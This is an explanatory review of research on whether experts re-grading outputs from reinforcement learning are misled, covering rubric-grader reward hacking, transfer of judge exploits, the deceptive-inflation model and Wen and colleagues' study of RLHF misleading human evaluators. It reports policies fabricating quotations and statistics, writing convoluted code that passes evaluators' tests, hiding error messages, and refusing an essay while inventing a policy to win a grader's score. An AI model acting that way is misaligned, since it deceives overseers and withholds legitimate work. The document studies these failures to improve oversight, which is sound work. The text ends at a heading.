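# Whether Expert Graders Are Misled by Outputs Optimized with Reinforcement Learning

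## How experts are used to check a reward during training

Developers train a language model by rewarding outputs that an automatic grader scores highly. To check the grader, they periodically ask experts to re-grade fresh outputs and compare the two sets of scores, treating the experts' scores as correct. But the experts may also be misled, because training favours whatever outputs the grader accepts, and a feature that makes a wrong output acceptable to the grader may also make it acceptable to a physician or an engineer.

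### Reinforcement learning with a rubric grader

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an update changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a copy of it saved during training a checkpoint. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt and used an update that compares responses to the same prompt with one another.

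Most set-ups also include a penalty that slows the policy's drift from a reference model but doesn't prevent it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the policy's distribution over responses and the reference model's.

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a simple check of whether the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests. No short program can check whether a reply to a patient's question about chest pain is accurate, complete, relevant and safe. For such tasks, developers use a rubric grader, a language model that scores the response against a written list of criteria.

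Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward from a rubric in which each criterion has a positive weight if it describes something desirable and a negative weight if it describes a fault. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria met and the faults avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for warning of an interaction and −2 for inventing a reference. A response that names the drug, omits the warning and invents nothing earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the grader mistakes a vague sentence for the warning, the same response earns 1.0. The update uses only this score, the training reward, so it makes vague sentences of that kind more frequent.

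### Why a test before training is not enough

Developers test graders before relying on them. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) compared candidate graders with human experts on 940 criteria. The chosen grader reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) selected a grader using 40 responses from the base policy, with the majority verdict of three leading language models as the reference. A test like this covers only outputs from before training.

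During training, the outputs shift towards whatever the grader rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the problem this causes for a reward model, a network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. The network learns from the original model's outputs but then has to score those of a policy that has moved away from them. The paper addresses this by collecting human labels on the current policy's outputs throughout training and retraining the reward model 19 times. The fresh labels mattered for summarization but not for simpler style tasks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on a fixed benchmark may be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes.

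A check made before training can miss how unreliable a grader will become during training, as runs by Mahmoud and colleagues show. On medical responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger language models on 82.9% of criteria. The researchers then trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 25 steps they examined the criteria it had newly begun to credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the first measurement and 65% by the end. With a better grader, which initially agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

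This result is not evidence about experts, because the reference consists of language models standing in for people. It is also hard to interpret, because the share of new credits that are wrong can rise either when the grader becomes easier to fool or when the policy has already made the real improvements it can.

High-scoring outputs can be quite crude. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly asserted that its responses satisfied the rubric, and the grader could award high scores even when the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for was missing. At step 600, all eight responses to a prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2% of cases, so the score could not separate good responses from bad ones. The researchers re-graded suspicious responses from many training steps, using a language model that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. A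 sample from the untrained policy would presumably have contained few false claims of satisfying the rubric to test the grader on.

### The procedure, and two cases

Expert re-grading applies the same idea with people in place of the second model. It starts with a sample. Developers choose several checkpoints, late ones included, and draw responses at random from each. The experts should not know which checkpoint a response comes from, or what reward it received, since either could colour their verdict. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took this precaution in an audit where five authors labelled 120 responses from before, around and after the point at which a known trick took hold in training. The labellers saw neither the training step nor the reward. (They judged whether the trick was visible,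 not whether the response was good.)

The experts then grade the outputs, normally with the automatic grader's rubric, and the developers compare the two sets of scores. For met-or-not-met verdicts, they usually calculate the percentage that match and kappa. For scores on a scale, they often use the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference regardless of direction.

The last step is to decide whether to keep trusting the reward. Training continues if the expert and automatic scores match, but if they diverge, someone has to find out why. *APTER* (2026), which brings in experts while the training data are being constructed, distinguishes several outcomes, and the expert's decision is final in each. The expert may confirm that a low score reflects a real fault in the response, correct the automatic score without changing the rubric, rewrite a rubric that points in the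 wrong direction, or revise a single badly worded criterion.

Wang and colleagues also report a small check of automatic scores against human ones. To watch a policy exploit a flaw in its grader, they built in the flaw themselves. The training reward was the score from an ordinary rubric grader plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a planted feature, such as praise of the response within the response. In six of eight settings the policy learned to collect the bonus, and typically the training reward kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. Interpreting this pattern as exploitation depends on the ordinary score being a fair measure of quality. To test that, the researchers sampled 24 evaluation steps at random across training runs, and two of them re-scored the responses under the same rubrics and scoring guidelines, splitting the work. The mean absolute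 error between the human and automatic scores was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers concluded that the ordinary score "accurately mirrors human judgment".

This checks only one component of the training reward, the ordinary score, and leaves out the planted bonus. The figure pools all 24 steps, so an error that grew late in training would be hidden in the average. It is also a mean absolute error, so a grader that is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh can have the same figure as one that always errs in the policy's favour. The account doesn't report how often the two authors agreed with each other, and it doesn't describe them as experts, although one of the two datasets consists of medical conversations. The people and the grader used the same rubric, so both could miss anything it omits.

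*RAR^2* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards with expert judgments. Three human experts assessed 100 samples drawn during training on each of two benchmarks, one in medicine and one in finance and law. One reward was an ordinary rubric reward, and the other queried the grader several times and discarded criteria on which its verdicts fluctuated. The filtered version agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time under all four graders tested, with gains over the ordinary reward of 10.96% to 26.10%. Removing the randomness from the grader's output made its verdicts more repeatable, but agreement with the experts fell by more than 15%. Repeated queries will not reveal errors that a grader makes consistently, which explains why developers also want people to check the reward.

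Some comparisons with human experts don't use outputs from the model being trained. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of language models against medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 labels in each field, but the responses came from older GPT-4 models rather than the policies they had trained. They therefore present the result as evidence that the panel can apply rubrics in general, not as a direct test on their own training outputs.

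### Correctness, human verdict and training reward

All these human comparisons use human scores as a gold signal, the judgement that researchers treat as the truth when they test another judgement. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explicitly take human evaluation as ground truth, assuming that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol resolves it. This carries little risk when researchers want to learn which of two chatbots people prefer, because the preference is what they are measuring. But whether a drug dose is safe does not depend on what the physician who reads it concludes.

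Three quantities therefore need separate names:

- Correctness is whether an output is right in fact, whatever any grader says of it.
- The human verdict is whether the expert accepts the output as right.
- The training reward is the score that the update raises.

A response might recommend 50 mg of a drug when the right dose is 5 mg, and justify it fluently. The rubric grader may still credit the response for stating a dose and giving reasons, and a physician with a long queue may find the reasons persuasive and let it pass. Re-grading would then record a match, because it compares the expert's verdict with the training reward and assumes the expert is right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) explains that if human labels contain errors and researchers treat them as correct anyway, the error rates they compute for an automatic grader describe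 its agreement with the human annotator.

The relation between correctness and verdicts is simple arithmetic when each verdict is either accept or reject. (For a rubric, the same arithmetic applies criterion by criterion.) Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. A grader's true positive rate is the share of right outputs that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Every accepted output is either right or wrong, so the two groups add up:

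acceptance rate = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

Lee and colleagues derive this identity for language models as graders, and Choi and colleagues state it for human graders. Suppose an expert reads 100 outputs from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one. Half the outputs in each batch are right, and the expert accepts 90% of the right ones both times. But the expert accepts 20% of the wrong outputs in the early batch and 50% in the late one.

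| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Right outputs accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 25 |
| All outputs accepted | 55 | 70 |

The acceptance rate has risen by 15 points, but the policy is no more accurate than before, so a developer who saw only the bottom row would mistakenly report progress.

If the error rates are known, the identity can be turned round to recover accuracy:

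accuracy = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

At the early checkpoint, the formula gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50, the correct value. At the late checkpoint, a developer who still uses the old false positive rate gets (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.71. The policy appears to have improved by 21 points because the expert's false positive rate has risen. With the new rate of 50%, the formula again gives 0.50.

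The correction therefore depends on the grader's error rates staying stable. Lee and colleagues allow accuracy to differ between the outputs used to measure those rates and the outputs under evaluation, but their main analysis requires the error rates to be the same for both. They justify this by noting that evaluators commonly use the same grader and instructions in both cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states a similar condition for reusing a grader's measured rates on a new model.

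Keeping the grader and the instructions fixed offers less protection during reinforcement learning, because the wrong outputs at step 400 may not resemble those at step 0. Lee and colleagues themselves list response length and style among the factors that may influence a verdict, and training alters both. In the medical run with the weaker grader, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the average response grow to about four times its original length.

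Collecting more labels of the same kind gives a more precise acceptance rate but does not show how many of the accepted outputs are wrong. Choi and colleagues show that researchers can recover accuracy if they can estimate human error rates from a separate set of cases already known to be correct or incorrect. If human reliability is unknown, one verdict per output is generally not enough to determine accuracy. A developer tracking a policy through training would need to estimate these error rates for both early and late checkpoints. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report such estimates for their human graders. They report how closely people and an automatic grader agreed, which may be poor evidence of accuracy if the experts' false positive rate changed during training.

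## Why training against one grader could mislead another

The worry that training could make wrong outputs more convincing to people is older than rubric graders. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. Persuading someone is easy to measure, so trial and error can improve it, whereas helping them find out what is true requires understanding why a method works. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two, because it can try a huge number of strategies. In a comment under the post, he imagined systems trained to bring about scenes that people rate as acceptable on video, and predicted that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong.

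For expert re-grading, the argument has four premises:

1. Graders, human or automatic, accept some wrong outputs because of features other than correctness, such as fluency, consistent argument, cited evidence and the absence of familiar mistakes.
2. The training reward pays for some of these features.
3. Training strengthens them in outputs that stay wrong.
4. Experts respond to them too, and cannot check everything else.

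Therefore, the experts' false positive rate rises during training. Much of the evidence on the premises comes from experiments that used language models as graders, which provide little information about how experts respond.

### Features that win acceptance

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school-level word problems. The reward came from a fixed language model that was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. In one problem, about how many pictures three children drew altogether, the policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest of the main graders accepted the solution. Even before reinforcement learning, the graders accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong solutions, at a threshold that accepted 80% of correct ones.

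People have similar biases. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

Some of these features are good evidence. Consistent arguments are more often right than inconsistent ones, for example, so it is sensible for a physician to give weight to consistency. But consistency is informative only while it is more common in right outputs than in wrong ones. If training makes wrong outputs consistent too, a physician who gives consistency the same weight as before will judge less reliably.

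### Weaknesses that people do not share

A more serious objection is that the automatic grader may have weaknesses that no person has. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested graders that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. One accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. A policy that learned to write such strings would fool its grader, but expert re-grading would expose it at once.

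However, a policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the number of wrongly rewarded responses it can expect per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses showing the pattern × the grader's false positive rate for it

In the researchers' 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy always exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first, but that pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six. Meaningless strings naturally have very low exposure. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families of tricks under study. The researchers had to plant the strings in fine-tuning data to see exploitation, and three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

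Fluent wrong solutions are far more common than absurd ones. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step. If half of those were wrong and the grader accepted a quarter of the wrong ones, it would wrongly reward 32 responses per step. No pattern in their main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92. The comparison is loose because wrong solutions do not form a single pattern, but it suggests why a policy might learn to make plausible errors before absurd ones. The outputs that fooled Wang's graders were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip.

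Some rewards are designed to resemble human judgment. For a programming task, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for correctness and 0.63 between two evaluators. The policy was therefore training on something closer to human approval than to correctness. A rubric grader isn't designed to resemble human judgment in this way, so developers would have to measure how much its weaknesses overlap with those of their experts.

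Among language models, the overlap in which errors fool them varies. Wang gave a Llama grader wrong solutions that had fooled Qwen graders. The score is 0 if the Llama grader accepts wrong solutions no more often than before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them. Solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen grader scored at most 0.05. Those that had fooled the two larger ones scored between 0.07 and 0.36, though some of these were right answers that the scoring program had misread. Perhaps a stronger grader rejects the cruder errors, and those that remain are more likely to fool other graders too, but one pair of model families is weak evidence for this.

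### Policies that misled stronger graders

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) found much stronger transfer. The study used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold signal. It trained smaller graders on that model's scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and then used these graders to reward the policies. Some of the graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

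Policies trained against graders that scored without reasoning came close to full marks from those graders, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b then fell. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented this. Policies trained against reasoning graders scored highly with both those graders and gpt-oss-120b. Measuring each grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training would not have predicted the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning scored 87.8, slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader at 85.9.

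The high scores went to bad answers. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by praise for the refusal and an invented policy banning essays. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the response a 9. The researchers saw the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. They had already instructed the grader to mark down any output crafted to win a high score, and rewording the instructions further did not help.

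The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, and 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. A second Llama policy, whose training grader compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. This policy attributed extra requirements to the user and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept those requirements as genuine. Policies built on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

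Both of the misled graders, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are language models. The first was not independent of the training, because the graders that supplied the reward had learned from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without that reasoning, policies trained against those graders no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. The GPT-4.1 result is better evidence that separate graders can share a weakness, although OpenAI made both models. The study shows that exploits can transfer between models, but this one relies on a weakness that people are unlikely to share, since an expert expecting an essay would hardly accept a refusal to write one.

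### When being right is easier

Training might also make outputs correct instead of convincing, if correctness is the easier way to earn reward. Lyu and colleagues found evidence for this when they sorted problems by how often the original policy solved them in eight attempts. Training led to exploitation in 12 of 21 runs with planted strings on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice, compared with none of 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times.

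The explanation lies in how the update compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose a grader accepts a share *q* of eight responses. The update then gives each accepted response a weight, its advantage:

advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

If the grader accepts only one response in a group, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only accepted response, in which case the update strengthens it much more than it would on an easy problem, where the grader also accepts several correct answers. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

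So the objection is sound for problems the policy can often solve, but weaker for hard problems, which are presumably where developers most want an expert's opinion.

Even when a policy can improve, training against a grader may not improve it. When Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy on new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. In training against the language-model graders, no pairing of policy and grader gained more than 4 points on average at any stage, and several lost a lot. With one mid-sized grader, acceptance of the smaller policy's solutions to new problems rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The grader's false positive rate on solutions to the training problems rose from 27% to 86%. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with correctness as the reward, so its failure to improve was not specific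 to the graders. These were small models, and the training included no penalty for drift.

### Experts who check

Probably the best reason to doubt that experts share a rubric grader's errors is that experts can check an output as well as read it. A physician can look up a dose, and an engineer can run a program. A check that covers the faulty point will expose the error however well the output is written, but experts can check only what they think to examine and have time for. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment could run the code, and they still accepted a larger share of wrong programs after the model was trained.

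*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how people judge outcomes they can only partly observe. In this model, the policy has access to the full state of the world, but the person sees only some observations. The person uses them to form a belief about what happened, estimates its value, and tends to prefer the outcome with the higher estimate. If the learning procedure doesn't account for the person's incomplete view, it rewards the apparent value of the policy's actions instead of their true value.

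One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who reads only the log, and finds no mention of an installation, cannot tell whether the assistant never tried or failed and hid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden failure is worth −6, a reported failure −5 and no attempt 0. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −0.6, well above the −5 for a reported failure. The assistant therefore scores higher by hiding the failure, although hiding it makes the true outcome worse.

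Lang and colleagues measure such mistakes in both directions:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two ways a policy can fail relative to a reference policy. It shows "deceptive inflation" if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher, and "overjustification" if its average underestimation error and true value are both lower. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Its main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is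 best by true value but not by apparent value.

The theorem applies to training on the person's own feedback. In expert re-grading, the reward comes from an automatic grader, so the result carries over only if the expert and the grader have similar blind spots. They can share a blind spot even if they reason differently. If both see only the response, neither can detect an error that the response doesn't reveal, such as an invented test result that fits the rest of the text. Giving the expert more information than the grader had would remove that source of shared error.

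Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values or hold beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment. They also show that the discrepancy disappears if the person knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Experts in a blind re-grading don't know which checkpoint wrote a response, let alone exactly how that checkpoint behaves.

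### Persuasion, obscurity and selection

An expert's false positive rate can rise for at least three reasons. The first is persuasion, where wrong outputs seem to give better reasons for accepting them. The second is obscurity, where errors become harder to find, for instance because the code is more tangled. The third is selection, where training removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, so the average wrong output is harder to spot even though no individual output has become more misleading.

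Wen and colleagues found possible signs of all three. After training, their question-answering policy fabricated evidence that evaluators found more convincing than the earlier policy's sometimes nonsensical fabrications. Wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. They were also less likely to contain the easily spotted mistakes that evaluators often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

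The policy doesn't need to intend any of this. The update strengthens whatever the grader accepted, whether or not the policy represents the reader's beliefs. Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation compares averages and doesn't mention intent. Wen and colleagues call the effect they study unintended, but they are referring to the developers' intent, not the policy's.

Selection can raise the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that experts accept, while making the experts' approval more trustworthy. Suppose a policy gets 40 of 100 outputs wrong. Thirty of the errors are obvious, and experts accept 10% of them. The other ten are subtle, and experts accept 60% of them. If training fixes 25 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the false positive rate rises from 22.5% to about 43%, but the expected number of wrong outputs that experts accept falls from 9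 to 6.5.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 30 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 |
| Obvious errors accepted | 3 | 0.5 |
| Subtle errors accepted | 6 | 6 |
| All errors accepted | 9 | 6.5 |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 43% |

The false positive rate nearly doubles even though no output became more deceptive, while the expected number of wrong outputs that experts accept falls from 9 to 6.5. If experts accept 90% of correct outputs throughout, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from about 14% to 8%. The higher false positive rate still matters for measurement, because a correction that uses the old rate would now estimate accuracy at 90% when it is actually 85%.

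Counting wrongly accepted outputs as a share of all outputs, as well as of the wrong ones, helps show whether training did more than fix errors. If training only fixes errors, the share of all outputs cannot rise. In Wang's run with the mid-sized grader, that share rose on new problems. At the start, the grader accepted 57% of solutions, so at most 57% were both wrong and accepted. At the end, it accepted 91% and only 25% were right, so at least 66% were both wrong and accepted.

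Persuasion and obscurity are harder to tell apart, because both can lead experts to accept more errors. The experts' verdicts on correct outputs may help distinguish them. Tangled code should also make a correct program harder to confirm, so obscurity might lower the true positive rate, whereas more persuasive writing should raise it or leave it unchanged.

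## The main experiment on human evaluators and the dispute over it

The most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes people accept more wrong outputs comes from Wen and colleagues. They had people judge a policy's outputs from before and after this training, and compared the verdicts with known correct answers. They released the paper in September 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025.

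Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the training reward imitates human judgments instead of following a rubric. They expected such a reward to inherit human weaknesses, such as a liking for rhetoric, and the policy to exploit them. Earlier researchers had studied misleading models by prompting for the behaviour, fine-tuning on it, or designing a reward to encourage it. Wen and colleagues said they had instead used a standard training procedure, and the later dispute is mostly about that claim.

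### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Panels of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it.

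The second task was programming, using algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, and each test pairs an input with its known correct output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, so the wrong programs included some that failed only one test and some that failed most of them.

Both starting policies were small. For reading, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained these policies against three rewards:

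- The task-specific reward for reading came from a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate. Those people had no time limit.
- The general reward for reading came from a reward model that had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies.
- The programming reward was the one already described, for passing the two simplest unit tests. These were the tests that the most programs from the starting policy could pass.

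### The evaluators and their instructions

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers for the reading task through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they recruited 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. It is an open question whether these evaluators count as experts. The researchers initially hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the main experiment excluded the most credulous candidates.

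A reader saw the passage, the question, both options and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. A programmer had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and collected verdicts on the outputs of both the untrained and the trained policy. They didn't tell the evaluators which policy had written an output, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

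Evaluators stated how confident they were that the output was correct, choosing from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. They paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For programmers, the pay also depended on confidence:

| Programmer's verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly confident (75%) | $4 | $2 |
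| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this scheme, a programmer with no idea whether a program works earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be fairly confident and $2 by admitting to being unsure. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers and warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. But the scheme rewarded correct verdicts, so the evaluators had no financial reason to let errors through.

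### What changed after training

People accepted the trained policies' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Acceptance rose by 6.0 percentage points in reading with the task-specific reward, 9.4 in reading with the general reward, and 14.3 in programming.

| Training reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after |
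|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. People accepted wrong outputs about one and a half times as often as before. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong in 58.5% of their verdicts, which is worse than chance.

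Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. Because both rates cover the same questions, selection between easy and hard questions cannot explain the difference. Selection could still operate within a question if the trained policy makes a subtler mistake than the untrained one.

The restriction also makes the sample smaller. The researchers drew 200 questions, half that both versions got right and half that both got wrong, then added 50 on which the versions differed. They reweighted the verdicts to estimate overall acceptance and error rates. That leaves about 100 questions for each false positive rate. If the verdicts are treated as independent, each increase has a margin of sampling error of roughly 13 points either way. The programming increase could then be anywhere from about 5 to 32 points, so it is fairly clear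 that the rate rose, but not by how much.

The increase was spread across most evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% of readers with the general reward, and 90% of programmers. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively, though the test on programmers included only ten people.

The evaluators also tried no less hard on the trained policy's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, averaging 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

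Confidence rose along with acceptance, but differently in the two tasks. Readers more often said they were certain that a wrong answer was right. Programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, even though claiming certainty would have paid better. The researchers suggest that programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

The published changes also allow an estimate of what happened to the true positive rate. A verdict is wrong when the evaluator accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one. If accuracy stays the same, wrongly accepted outputs add equally to the acceptance rate and the error rate, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

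change in acceptance rate − change in error rate = 2 × accuracy × change in true positive rate

In programming, the left side is 14.3 − 14.4, or about zero, so evaluators accepted correct programs about as often as before. For reading, accuracy was near 50%, so the true positive rate rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 with the task-specific one. These estimates are rough, because even a small change in accuracy would shift them. Still, they suggest that training with the task-specific reward made evaluators worse at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones, rather than simply more lenient.

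### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward. They rewarded the reading policy for choosing the right option and the programming policy for passing all the unit tests. People then judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while acceptance rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. The researchers conclude that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led the policies to exploit human weaknesses.

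This is a good comparison for programming, where evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated. The comparison is harder to interpret for reading. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not encourage good arguments, and the arguments were generally unconvincing. Many readers answered that they were unsure, which counted as rejection. The false positive rate may therefore have stayed low because the arguments were poor, not because readers had become better at spotting errors.

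### How the outputs misled people

The reading policies often invented evidence. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the untrained policy gave a general argument that publishers would gain. The trained policy supported the same wrong answer with fabricated quotations that gave figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

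Other arguments used real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story from the dataset, are robots or an alien race. Both versions of the policy wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. The evaluator noticed that the untrained policy's quotation did not rule out robots, but accepted what the trained policy quoted as the evidence needed. Checking quotations against the passage exposes invented ones, but it doesn't help much when a quotation is genuine and the contrary evidence is elsewhere in the story.

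Training also removed some of the flaws that had revealed wrong answers. The untrained policy's argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. The trained policy argued more consistently, but its reasoning could still be bad. When asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, it answered that hybrid journals practise "green" open access because they let authors pay for open access. That conclusion doesn't follow, but the evaluator found the logic reasonable.

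In programming, the evaluators' own tests misled them. In one problem, each customer in a cinema queue buys a 25-rouble ticket with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program must decide whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give them change. If the first customer pays with a 25 and the second with a 100, the answer is no, because the clerk needs 75 in change and has only 25.

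A correct program keeps count of the notes in the till. The clerk gives a 25 as change for a 50. The change for a 100 is a 50 and a 25 if possible, and otherwise three 25s. Neither version of the policy wrote such a program.

The untrained policy's program looked at the notes that the previous one or two customers had paid with, without first checking that there had been two previous customers. Evaluators had little trouble spotting the faulty line and rejecting the program.

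The trained policy's program was wrong too, but it checked its position in the queue before looking back. It kept a running count and combined this with conditions on the previous two customers' notes in convoluted branches. The evaluators saw no obvious mistake, so they wrote five tests. The program passed all five, and they accepted it. The case doesn't include the queue lengths in those tests. If the queues were short, most of the notes in the till would have come from the last few customers, and a program that looks back only two places could easily have given the right answer.

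Wen and colleagues also report that wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained policy typically failed the first test. The more convincing program was sometimes the worse one. On one problem, evaluators accepted the trained policy's program, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, and rejected the untrained policy's program, which passed 58.3%. The untrained policy's program had a separate checking function, where the error was easy to find.

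This may explain why the true positive rate in programming hardly changed even though the code became harder to read. Evaluators who cannot follow a program and rely on a few simple tests will accept correct programs, which pass those tests, but also wrong programs that handle simple inputs.

The researchers modelled the programming reward on the evaluators' tests, so the policy could learn to pass those tests without access to them.

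### Probes of the policy's internal state

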